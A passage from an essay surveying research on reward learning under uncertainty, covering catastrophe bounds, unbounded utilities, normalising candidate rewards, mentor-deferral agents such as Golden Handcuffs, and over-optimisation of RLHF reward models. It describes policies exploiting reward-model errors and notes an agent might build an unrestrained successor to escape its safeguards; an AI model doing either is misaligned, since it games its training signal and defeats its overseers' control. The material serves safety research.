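One of Demski's commenters suggested that the space need not contain the true utility function, as long as for every plan our actual preferences would veto, at least one candidate would veto it too. This requires less breadth, but an agent that maximises the average can still override a candidate's veto. The agent would need a rule that gives each candidate a real veto, which has the drawbacks described above.

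### Rewards that carry little information

Marklund and colleagues, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the problem from the other end. They ask how much a fixed reward function must reveal about the true one before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. An agent that acts without any knowledge is usually harmless, since an untrained robot just falls over. An agent that understands the world well and maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange it completely. The paper calls a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ set between these two levels of performance. To stay above the threshold, the proxy reward $\hat r$ must carry at least this much information about the true reward $r^*$:

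$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\Big\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right).$$

Here $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which the agent could bring about any particular outcome. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best reward function that contains no information. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins with these chances of heads. The division by $p_{\text{att}}$ is there because the designer can't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the reward has to identify many good ones.

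With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.001$ and $p_{\text{att}}$ of one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not much data. Marklund and colleagues arrive at a prohibitive amount of data for a coding agent by assuming that specifying a single outcome takes terabytes and that a safe reward requires specifying millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that the agent learns nothing about the reward of one outcome from the reward of another. A second theorem assumes instead that the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. The bound then depends on how attainable each group is. If the agent could reach some group a tenth of the time, the bound would fall to about 40 bits. Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalisation helps this much, because similar outcomes may be attainable or unattainable together.

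These results are relevant to averaging because the proof starts with the case in which the proxy equals the average true reward given everything the designer has communicated. So even a correct average can lead to catastrophe if it is based on too little information.

But in the theorem, the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent doesn't treat the environment as evidence of what people want. If doing nothing usually preserves a world that people have spent centuries improving, that is evidence about their preferences. An agent with a correct prior that used this evidence would do at least as well on average as one that acts without any knowledge, because it could always choose the same harmless policy. This supports Armstrong's claim about ideal beliefs, and also Demski's doubt that a real agent will have them.

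In November, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy revised the definition of catastrophe in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). Their earlier reference level was based on what a very competent agent would achieve with a goal unrelated to human preferences, but they dropped it because it depends on facts about the environment that are not obvious. The new definition compares the agent's performance with two other levels. *Baseline value* is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. *Orthogonal value* is the value of a sequence of states drawn from the simplest distribution that is independent of the true reward. In a small grid world where a person has been moving towards a goal, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half the benefit.

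The November paper proves that such a simple distribution can't put much probability on a rare set of outcomes, and desirable outcomes are presumably rare. It does not prove that an agent maximising an uninformed reward would produce outcomes like these.

The March paper also has a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' law. It concerns an agent that maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from a harmless default policy. If the designer can communicate any information at all, some proxy that requires no more than that amount makes the agent do better than the default, provided the penalty is strong enough. The only condition is that the best policies one could choose without any knowledge sometimes differ in true value. Demski had expected something similar of quantilisers, where greater certainty about the utility function makes it safe to optimise harder.

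## Extreme rewards: when improbable candidates decide the choice

An agent can maximise the average of its candidate rewards only if that average exists. If the coffee robot's prior on the rug penalty is the half-Cauchy with no cut-off, the mean penalty is infinite and the robot would take a detour of any length to avoid the rug. If the detour passes the cat, and the penalty for disturbing the cat has the same prior, both routes have an average reward of minus infinity and the robot has no basis for choosing.

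Priors with thinner tails, such as the half-normal one, avoid this problem. But de Blanc (2009) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that making the prior fall faster no longer helps once the space is broad enough. The agent in the paper knows its utility function but not its environment. It gives every environment that a computer program could simulate at least some positive probability set by a computable formula. A simplicity prior, which halves a program's probability for every extra bit of length, meets this condition. Utility depends on everything the agent will ever perceive. If a program can find perceptions with utility above any given number, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, expected utility is always undefined.

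The proof is easiest to follow in an earlier version, from de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*:

1. List all programs, and let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ can output. No computable function $f$ can stay above $B$. If one did, someone could write a program that works out its own place $n$ in the list and outputs $f(n)$, and then $B(n)$ would be at least $f(n)$ after all.
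2. For each program that outputs a number, there is an environment that reproduces everything the agent has observed so far and then delivers at least that much utility.
3. A computable formula limits how improbable these environments can be. Their utility therefore exceeds one divided by their probability infinitely often. Each time this happens, the environment adds at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum never settles.

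More evidence doesn't help, because these environments fit everything the agent has seen and their probability never falls below its prior value. Comparing two policies environment by environment doesn't help either, because a short program can make the enormous utility depend on which of two actions the agent takes, so the differences between the policies' utilities grow as fast as the utilities themselves. A value learner faces the same problem if it admits every computable rug penalty, since the hypothesis "the penalty is the output of this program" can be short even when the penalty is enormous.

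De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem. The theorem doesn't apply if utility depends on something other than the agent's perceptions. De Blanc calls the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions perhaps the most questionable in the paper, since it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than the families themselves. But a similar result may hold for other utility functions. An uncomputable utility function can also avoid the problem. If the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but every expected utility is finite, because utility grows much more slowly than the probabilities shrink. The designer could also admit fewer hypotheses. The simplest remedy may be to bound the utility function, and the 2007 paper shows that among computable utility functions,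 only bounded ones always have a well-defined expectation.

### Candidates without a common unit

Even when rewards are bounded, an improbable candidate can have too much influence because of the units in which it is written. Suppose one candidate has probability 0.99 and gives action A 1 point more than action B, while another has probability 0.01 and gives B 1 point more than A. The agent chooses A. If we multiply every reward in the second candidate by 1,000, its contribution grows from 0.01 to 10 and the agent chooses B. Yet the multiplication doesn't change how the second candidate ranks policies, so a perfectly rational person would behave the same way with either version.

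Armstrong's conditions for safe averaging included a common scale for all the candidates. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, examines how to find one. It discusses people who are unsure which moral theory is right and who weight each theory's assessment of an option by the theory's probability, as a value learner does with candidate reward functions. One example is a choice that would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. The choice is wrong under average utilitarianism and required under total utilitarianism, and neither theory provides a unit for comparing how wrong it is to make the choice under the first with how wrong it is to refuse it under the second.

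The simplest method gives every candidate the same range, so that its best option scores 1 and its worst 0. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer to give every candidate the same variance across the options. They formalise in two ways the idea that each theory should have an equal say. Equal variance follows from reasonable assumptions under both formalisations, whereas equal range follows under only one.

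The choice of normalisation method matters a lot for tail hypotheses. With a million options, an ordinary candidate might give half of them 1 and the other half 0, while a tail hypothesis gives 0 to a single catastrophic option and 1 to the rest. With equal ranges, the gap between good and bad options is 1 for both candidates. With equal variances, it is 2 for the ordinary candidate and 1,000 for the tail hypothesis, because a candidate that gives nearly all the options the same reward has a tiny variance before scaling. If the ordinary candidate ranks the catastrophic option above the alternative, the tail hypothesis needs a probability above one half to prevent that choice under equal ranges, but only about 0.2% under equal variances.

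So equalising variance can increase an extreme candidate's influence, though it also limits that influence. With $N$ equally weighted options, the rewards a candidate gives any two of them can differ by at most $\sqrt{2N}$ standard deviations. With infinitely many options there is no such limit, and a candidate whose rewards have heavy enough tails, as the errors of a trained reward model can, may not have a finite variance to equalise.

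The designer also has to decide which options to use when scaling the candidates. Scaling them separately for each choice leads to cycles. Suppose three equally likely candidates rank three actions as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In a choice between two actions, scaling makes the gap between them the same size for every candidate, so the agent counts how many candidates favour each action. It picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each time by two to one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that every method of this kind produces cycles. They recommend a single scale based on all the choices the agent might face, weighted by their prior probabilities, which the designer would then have to specify.

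Adding an option that is best under no candidate can still change the agent's choice. Suppose one candidate, with probability 0.6, gives X a score of 1 and Y a score of 0, while another, with probability 0.4, does the reverse. The agent chooses X. Then a third option, Z, is added, which scores −9 under the first candidate and 0 under the second. If each candidate's scores are rescaled to a range of 1, the first candidate's gap between X and Y shrinks to 0.1, and the agent switches to Y. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by Armstrong, every scaling method has this problem unless it lets one candidate determine the result or sometimes picks an option that is worse than another under every candidate. Armstrong had worked on the question with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, and writes that in a certain sense the work failed, because no method was clearly the best.

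### Caps, cut-offs and the devil's offer

Putting candidate reward functions on a common scale doesn't settle how much influence an improbable one should have. The designer can let the stakes grow without limit, cap them, or tell the agent to ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that all three options have unpleasant consequences.

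In one thought experiment, someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each swap looks worth taking because it multiplies the number of years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket gives $10^{50{,}000}$ years with a probability of less than one in $10^{21}$, and its owner dies that night.

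Someone who accepts every swap is *reckless*, meaning they will give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. Someone who refuses one of the swaps, however large the prize, is *timid*. Beckstead and Thomas prove that the only way to avoid both is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. For an agent that maximises expected value, being reckless means having no upper limit on value, and being timid means having one.

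A reckless agent values some gambles above every outcome they can produce. The St Petersburg gamble yields 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so its expected value is infinite. The agent would trade any winnings, however large, for another chance to play. Beckstead and Thomas also describe a civilisation that is almost certain that infinite value is unattainable. If its members are reckless, they will probably spend nearly all their resources looking for it instead of building a utopia.

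A cap on value prevents this but makes the agent barely sensitive to further gains or losses near the limit. Suppose an agent counts harm to $n$ people as a loss of $1-e^{-n/1000}$, which never exceeds 1. Harming 2,000 people for certain is a loss of 0.86. A coin toss between harming nobody and harming a million has an expected loss of only 0.5, so the agent prefers the coin toss. Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of risk-seeking especially implausible. A cap on the total value of the world also makes decisions depend on things the agent can't affect. If enough good things have happened in distant galaxies, even ending extreme poverty here would count for almost nothing.

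Ignoring every outcome whose probability falls below some threshold is a flawed rule, because any outcome can be divided into less probable ones. Suppose the robot gives probability 0.1 to a rug penalty of 5 and ignores candidates with a probability below 0.001. If the designer replaces this candidate with 1,000 candidate penalties between 4.99 and 5.01, each with a probability of 0.0001, the robot ignores them all and the rug no longer affects its choice.

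Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version, which ignores the best and worst tails of the whole range of outcomes except to break ties. Dividing candidates into less probable ones does not undermine this version, but its choices depend heavily on the threshold. An agent that ignores the worst 0.2% of outcomes accepts the earlier action, which is worth +1 with probability 0.999 and −10,000 with probability 0.001, while an agent that ignores only the worst 0.05% refuses it. Small risks also add up. An agent that dismisses a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe each time it acts, and acts a million times, has a 63% chance of causing at least one.

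Capping most of the candidates isn't enough. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility and never goes against a preference that all its candidates share. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that its utility function is a weighted sum of the candidates' utility functions, each with a positive weight. If one candidate is unbounded, the sum is normally unbounded too, however small that candidate's weight. A value learner that assigns 99.9% probability to a reward function between 0 and 1, and 0.1% to one that counts years of happy life, will accept every one of the devil's swaps. Beckstead and Thomas note that this problem doesn't affect someone who acts only on the theory they consider most likely. In reward learning, Choi and Kim favoured that approach.

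### An extreme possibility added on purpose

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, turn the influence of extreme hypotheses into a safety device. They start from AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a simplicity prior over all computable environments. The rewards it actually receives always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and possibly a lot to lose. (Squeezing the real rewards into the top of the range that the prior allows has the same effect. $L=999$ corresponds to the top thousandth.)

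The designers also give the agent one or more *mentors*, which can be people or trusted policies. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. Value here is a discounted average of future rewards, scaled so that a constant reward of $r$ has a value of $r$. Let $P$ be the probability, according to the agent, that it will receive $-L$ forever from now on. In that case the value is $-L$, and otherwise it is at most 1, so

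$$V \;\le\; (1-P)\cdot 1 + P\cdot(-L) \;=\; 1-(L+1)P.$$

This reaches −1 when $P = 2/(L+1)$. The agent will therefore call the mentor at a probability of 0.002 when $L=999$, or 0.2 when $L=9$. The formula assumes the best possible reward, 1, in every other case, so an agent that expects less will call the mentor at a lower probability. If it expects 0.5, for example, a probability of 0.0015 is enough when $L=999$.

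In the earlier examples, an extreme candidate determines which action the agent takes, but here it determines whether the agent or the mentor acts. The agent doesn't have to find the least bad option in a situation it doesn't understand, and the mentor only has to know something safe to do, not recognise every possible catastrophe.

Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can learn from them. In the version that Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, such a period starts at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They prove that the agent becomes competitive with its best mentor. For any $\epsilon>0$,

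$$\frac{E\bigl[\#\{t\le T:\ \max_\tau V^\tau(h_t)-V^{\text{GH}}(h_t)\ge\epsilon\}\bigr]}{T^{2/3+\epsilon}} \;\to\; 0 \quad\text{as } T\to\infty.$$

Here $h_t$ is the history before step $t$, $V^{\text{GH}}$ is the true value of following the Golden Handcuffs agent from there, and $V^\tau$ is the true value of following mentor $\tau$. Mentors that the agent almost never samples are left out. The number of steps at which switching to a mentor would be noticeably better grows more slowly than the total number of steps, roughly as its two-thirds power. The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so it doesn't count opportunities that the agent has already lost.

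The agent eventually acts almost entirely on its own, but "eventually" can be a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, this schedule leaves the mentors in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and still about 4% around the trillionth. Calls for safety are extra. Their expected number over the agent's whole life is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where $w$ is the prior probability of the true environment. If a program of 100 bits describes that environment, this comes to about 62,000 steps for $L=9$ and 6.9 million for $L=999$.

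### Why the safety proof needs a very broad prior

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Imagine a computer that reads the agent's history while running a program made of random bits. The *stopping probability* $M(h)$ is the chance that it halts exactly at the end of history $h$. It is high when a short program can single out the present moment, as "halt when the robot first enters the cellar" does. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for some constant $C$,

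$$M(h) \ge \frac{C}{L+1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V(h)\le -1.$$

A mentor therefore takes over at every moment that is novel enough in this sense. It follows that if the shortest program that can recognise an event $E$ has $K(E)$ bits, and

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C'}$$

for another constant $C'$, then the agent will not cause $E$ on its own initiative until a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the $L$ needed to prevent it. One precedent may not be enough to free the agent, either. If $L$ is 1,000 times this minimum, mentors must have caused the event at least 36 times before the agent can.

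The proof constructs a bad hypothesis for each event $E$. It combines any program that predicts the agent's experience well with a second program that detects $E$. Until $E$ happens, the combination makes the same predictions as the original. When $E$ happens, it sets all further rewards to $-L$. The combination is longer than the original only by the length of the detector and a fixed piece of code, so a simplicity prior gives it a substantial fraction of the original's probability. The evidence can't reduce this fraction, because the two hypotheses have made the same predictions so far.

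The prior must therefore contain such a hypothesis for every event the designers might want to prevent, including those they haven't thought of. If they left out all programs that can distinguish the cellar from other rooms, no hypothesis would make the cellar in particular disastrous, and the proof would give no reason to expect the agent to stop at the door. A smaller space would be easier to compute with but would protect against fewer events. De Blanc's theorem does not apply here, despite the broad prior, because the rewards stay between $-L$ and 1.

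### What the handcuffs cost

No computer can run this agent, because it would have to consider every program. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it, since some evidence suggests that these networks favour simple explanations in a similar way. The two have not tested the idea in experiments, and the constants in the theorems are unknown, so nobody can yet say how large $L$ would have to be for a particular danger.

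The agent also avoids harmless novelty. It will not achieve a result that requires more skill than any mentor has and that a short enough program can recognise. A cure for a disease could meet both conditions. More adventurous mentors would relax this restriction, but someone would have to make sure they are safe. The guarantee depends on the mentors never causing the catastrophe, even when they take over in situations they would not have got into themselves.

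Finally, the agent might build a successor that has no such restraint. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem rules this out only if $L$ is large enough for the program that recognises when a successor is being built, and if no mentor has built one.

A prior over all programs inevitably includes hypotheses that stop making predictions, and the agent needs some way to value what follows. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the missing predictions can be interpreted as the agent's death or as ignorance about what comes next. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a dangerous one is equally likely to give a reward of 2 or end everything. If future rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and death counts as zero,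 always acting safely is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes these values to −2 and −1/3, so the agent now prefers the dangerous action. Ebtekar and Cohen count missing rewards as zero, but expect their results to hold for any value from $-L$ to 1, where $-L$ would treat ignorance as the worst case.

### A worst case within a fixed share of belief

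The earlier paper *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, which Cohen wrote with Marcus Hutter, reaches a similar guarantee without adding extreme rewards. Its agent collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among those models. Suppose it has three models, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. With $\beta=0.95$ it keeps the first two and ignores the third, even if the third predicts a disaster. With $\beta=0.98$ it keeps all three, so the least probable model can rule out a policy by itself.

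This approach ignores hypotheses whose probability is below a cut-off and applies a worst-case rule to the rest. In Golden Handcuffs, by contrast, an improbable hypothesis always counts in proportion to its probability and to how much is at stake if it is true.

The two safety proofs use nearly the same idea. For any event $E$, Cohen and Hutter consider a model $\mu_E$ that matches the real world until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. While $\mu_E$ is among the models that the agent keeps, any policy that immediately causes $E$ has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore does something else or, if every policy has a worst case of zero, asks its mentor to act. The probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time without the mentor is at least

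$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the model's prior probability. If that is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. Letting the mentor take every action for an initial period would help, because the agent could rule out many other models before it started to act.

This agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 1/2, and the mentor decides by tossing a fair coin. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. Cohen and Hutter prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, but not how quickly. Ebtekar and Cohen give a rate, allow several mentors, and have a safety condition that does not depend on the environment's complexity. But Cohen and Hutter can restrict their agent's models to those that run within a given time.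 The protection then covers only events that a program can recognise quickly, but the agent can be computed to a close approximation, though very slowly.

In both papers, the hypotheses are about environments that produce rewards, not about what people want. The agents observe every reward, so a long run of good ones lowers the probability they assign to disaster in familiar situations. A value learner doesn't observe the true reward, so if a designer gave it a candidate under which some ordinary action is worth $-L$, only human behaviour could count against that candidate, and good behaviour is often weak evidence about such stakes. The papers' guarantees also don't cover a reward signal that is wrong in familiar situations, since the agent will keep maximising it wherever the mentors have set a precedent.

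## Reward models for language models: capacity, extreme errors and rubrics

Developers often train language models on an estimated reward, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

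*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, gives a typical recipe. The developers took a pretrained language model with 72 billion parameters and added a layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. They then adjusted the parameters to make 82,000 recorded preferences as probable as possible under

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}},$$

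where $y^+$ is the answer that people preferred. This is the noisily rational human with two options and $\beta=1$. An answer that scores 1 point higher than its rival should win 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher should win 95% of the time.

The hypothesis space of a reward model is the set of functions its network can represent. Nobody writes a list of features, because the network already learned many during pretraining. Pretraining also acts loosely as a prior. Training starts from the pretrained parameters and, in this recipe, makes only one pass through the data, so it reaches some functions much more easily than others.

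Most of these systems keep one estimate of the reward and no posterior. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard output as "a single, deterministic reward". Such a model may give the same score to an answer unlike anything in its data as to one that the data strongly suggest is mediocre. It therefore can't hedge or ask questions as a value learner might.

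Developers can use the scores to select answers through *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one. They can also use the scores to train the language model through reinforcement learning. Many developers then penalise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model's answers and the original model's, because the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can be accurate on average and still do harm, because optimisation concentrates on answers whose scores are much too high.

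### Larger networks and over-optimisation

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. They used its preferences to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence from the original model, the gold score under best-of-n sampling followed

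$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with human rationality). The peak comes at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is worth $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles the largest possible gain, and the peak comes at four times the divergence.

Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies led to better gold scores overall. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The divergence penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence, so it worked like stopping the training early.

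Over-optimisation also occurs when developers train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports this, and also that smaller models rely more on simple features such as answer length.

The more recent results in *Nemotron-Cascade* also favour large reward models. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, accuracy rose from 92.0% with 7 billion parameters to 95.2% with 72 billion. The smaller models' scores depended more on style and less on overall quality, and the larger models handled unfamiliar answers better. Even so, the developers limited RLHF to prompts from the reward model's training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

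A larger network can represent more functions, but it also learns more in pretraining, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of breadth. One result suggests that the choice of starting network can matter far more. Two 14-billion-parameter reward models trained on the same preferences scored 93.2% and 46.4%. The developers had built the lower-scoring one on a network designed for step-by-step reasoning, and it scored 91.7% when they switched off its reasoning mode.

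Capacity can't make up for missing data indefinitely. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much true reward a developer can gain from $M$ comparisons if the new model may diverge from the original by at most $K$. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain is then at most

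$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. This limit applies however the developer uses the comparisons, so a larger reward model doesn't escape it. With $p=1$, the limit set by the data is $3.8\sigma$ for 600 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ for 300,000. Collecting 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. The formula also indicates how far to optimise. With 300,000 comparisons, a divergence above about 13 can't increase the guaranteed ceiling and risks over-optimisation.

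Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each proxy's highest gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which explained 97–99% of the variation when the preference labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted about as well. The researchers used the gold score to find each peak. A developer who relies on human judgements can't do this cheaply, and so might stop too early or too late and gain less.

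### How much evidence a larger class needs

Developers also train language models on examples of good answers. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, ask how many examples a learner needs if it knows only that the true reward function belongs to a given class. In the simplest case, each reward function in the class divides the possible answers to a question into correct and incorrect ones. The demonstrator always gives a correct answer but may choose among the correct ones in any way.

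Choosing the candidate that makes the demonstrations most probable can fail even with only two candidates. Suppose the true candidate accepts 11 answers to a question, a rival accepts 10, and only one answer is on both lists. The demonstrator always gives that answer. If the learner uses the noisily rational model, in which people choose evenly among correct answers, each demonstration has a probability of 1/11 under the true candidate and 1/10 under the rival. More demonstrations therefore only shift the learner further toward the rival. If it then picks evenly from the rival's list, it is right 10% of the time.

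Averaging over the candidates solves this example. If every candidate consistent with the demonstrations votes for the answers it accepts, the shared answer wins. A learner that maximised its posterior mean reward would choose the same answer if it started with a uniform prior and only ruled out candidates that reject a demonstrated answer. But learning this way can be very slow, and Joshi and colleagues show that with a million candidates the vote makes 499,999 mistakes in the worst case.

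Their improved method changes the weights of the votes:

1. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer with the most weight behind it.
2. When the demonstrator's answer arrives, the learner drops every candidate that rejects it.
3. The learner doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that rejects the answer the learner gave.

The total weight never grows, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrator's, which makes the weight removed in step 2 at least as large as the weight added in step 3. Each time the learner makes a mistake, the true candidate's weight doubles. Since that weight can't exceed the original total, the learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal R|$ mistakes, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidates. For a million candidates, the limit is 19 mistakes. If the learner may offer three answers and needs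 only one of them to be correct, a similar method makes at most 9.

Broadening the class therefore requires little extra data, as long as the class contains the true reward function and the learner hedges in the right way. The learner doesn't have to identify that function. For neural networks, though, the guarantee is weak. A network with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each can represent at most $2^{32N}$ functions, so the logarithm is at most $32N$. With 7 billion parameters, this comes to 224 billion, far more than the number of examples any developer collects. A computer also couldn't store a separate weight for every possible network. Practical reward models need far less data, presumably because pretraining has already made most of those functions very unlikely outcomes.

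### Preferences that no score can fit

Some preference data cannot be represented exactly by any reward model that gives each answer one score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers to one prompt. People prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3. This can happen even if every person is consistent, for instance if a third of them rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B.

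Under the standard formula, the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. A probability of 2/3 means odds of 2 to 1, so a perfect fit would require

$$r(A)-r(B)=r(B)-r(C)=r(C)-r(A)=\ln 2.$$

The three differences must add up to zero, because every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. But the equations require a total of $3 \ln 2$, or about 2.08, so no set of scores can satisfy them, however large the network that produces the scores. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts that people are indifferent between them.

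Dong and colleagues divide the resulting error into two parts. *Embedding loss* arises when the network's internal representation doesn't distinguish between different answers. *Agreement cost* arises when it does distinguish between them but no set of scores fits the preferences. Suppose a crude representation merges A and C into one answer. People prefer A to B as strongly as they prefer B to C, so the network gives B and the merged answer the same score, and the cycle is hidden. The prediction and the average error of 0.057 nats per comparison are the same as before (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). However, the error is all embedding loss with the crude representation and all agreement cost with a full one.

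The researchers prove that refining the representation never increases a measure of the information lost and never decreases a lower bound on the agreement cost. In tests on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the representation grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, which they take as evidence that a representation can be too rich. That conclusion seems too strong. If a larger representation contains a smaller one, a scoring function can ignore the extra detail, so the best achievable total can't get worse. The intermediate minimum probably reflects how the researchers fitted the scores.

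More capacity thus can't fix this kind of misfit, but the space can also be broadened by letting the model give a separate score for each group of people. That model would fit the example, because each group has a consistent ranking. The system would then have to decide how much weight to give each group's ranking when it chooses an answer.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

A reward model that fits its data well may still score a few answers far too high. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility of an answer and $X$ is the error. They find that whether penalising divergence from the original model protects against these overestimates depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential.

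Suppose an answer from the original model has an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. The language model can raise its average score by about 10 or more by giving answers with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases, which makes its divergence from the original model only about 0.08 nats. With errors above a million, one in 100,000 answers is enough for the same gain, and the divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. With even larger errors, the average score can be made arbitrarily high with almost no divergence. Nearly all the answers are the same as before, so their average true utility hardly changes.

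If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would take a divergence of at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit if error and true utility are light-tailed, independent of each other and otherwise well behaved, and true utility has no upper limit. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. The heavy-tailed result proves that useless policies with high scores and low divergence exist, but it doesn't prove that training will find one.

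They then examined two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. Starling also scored 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, a much more realistic source, and these scores looked light-tailed.

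Random samples may miss very rare answers, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. Using the best one they found in 1% of answers would raise the average score by less than 0.03, and the sequence is so improbable under Llama that this would cause a divergence of about 13 nats. This result is reassuring about these two models, but it doesn't establish that the errors are light-tailed, or that the errors of later reward models will be.

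A heavy tail of this kind occurs across the outputs that one reward function scores, whereas a tail hypothesis is an improbable candidate among several reward functions. A standard reward model keeps only one candidate, so it has no tail hypotheses, but it may still overrate a few answers enormously. A value learner may have a tail hypothesis even if none of its candidates has a heavy-tailed distribution of scores. Capping the scores prevents the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe.

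### Several reward models, or a distribution over one

According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), early attempts to make reward models more robust used larger models and more of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes an *ensemble*, a set of separately trained reward models, as a practical way to represent uncertainty, citing 2023 work by Coste and colleagues. A worst-case ensemble gives each answer the lowest score any member gives it. This is the minimum rule that Armstrong criticised and the Lavaland robot used, applied to a handful of networks.

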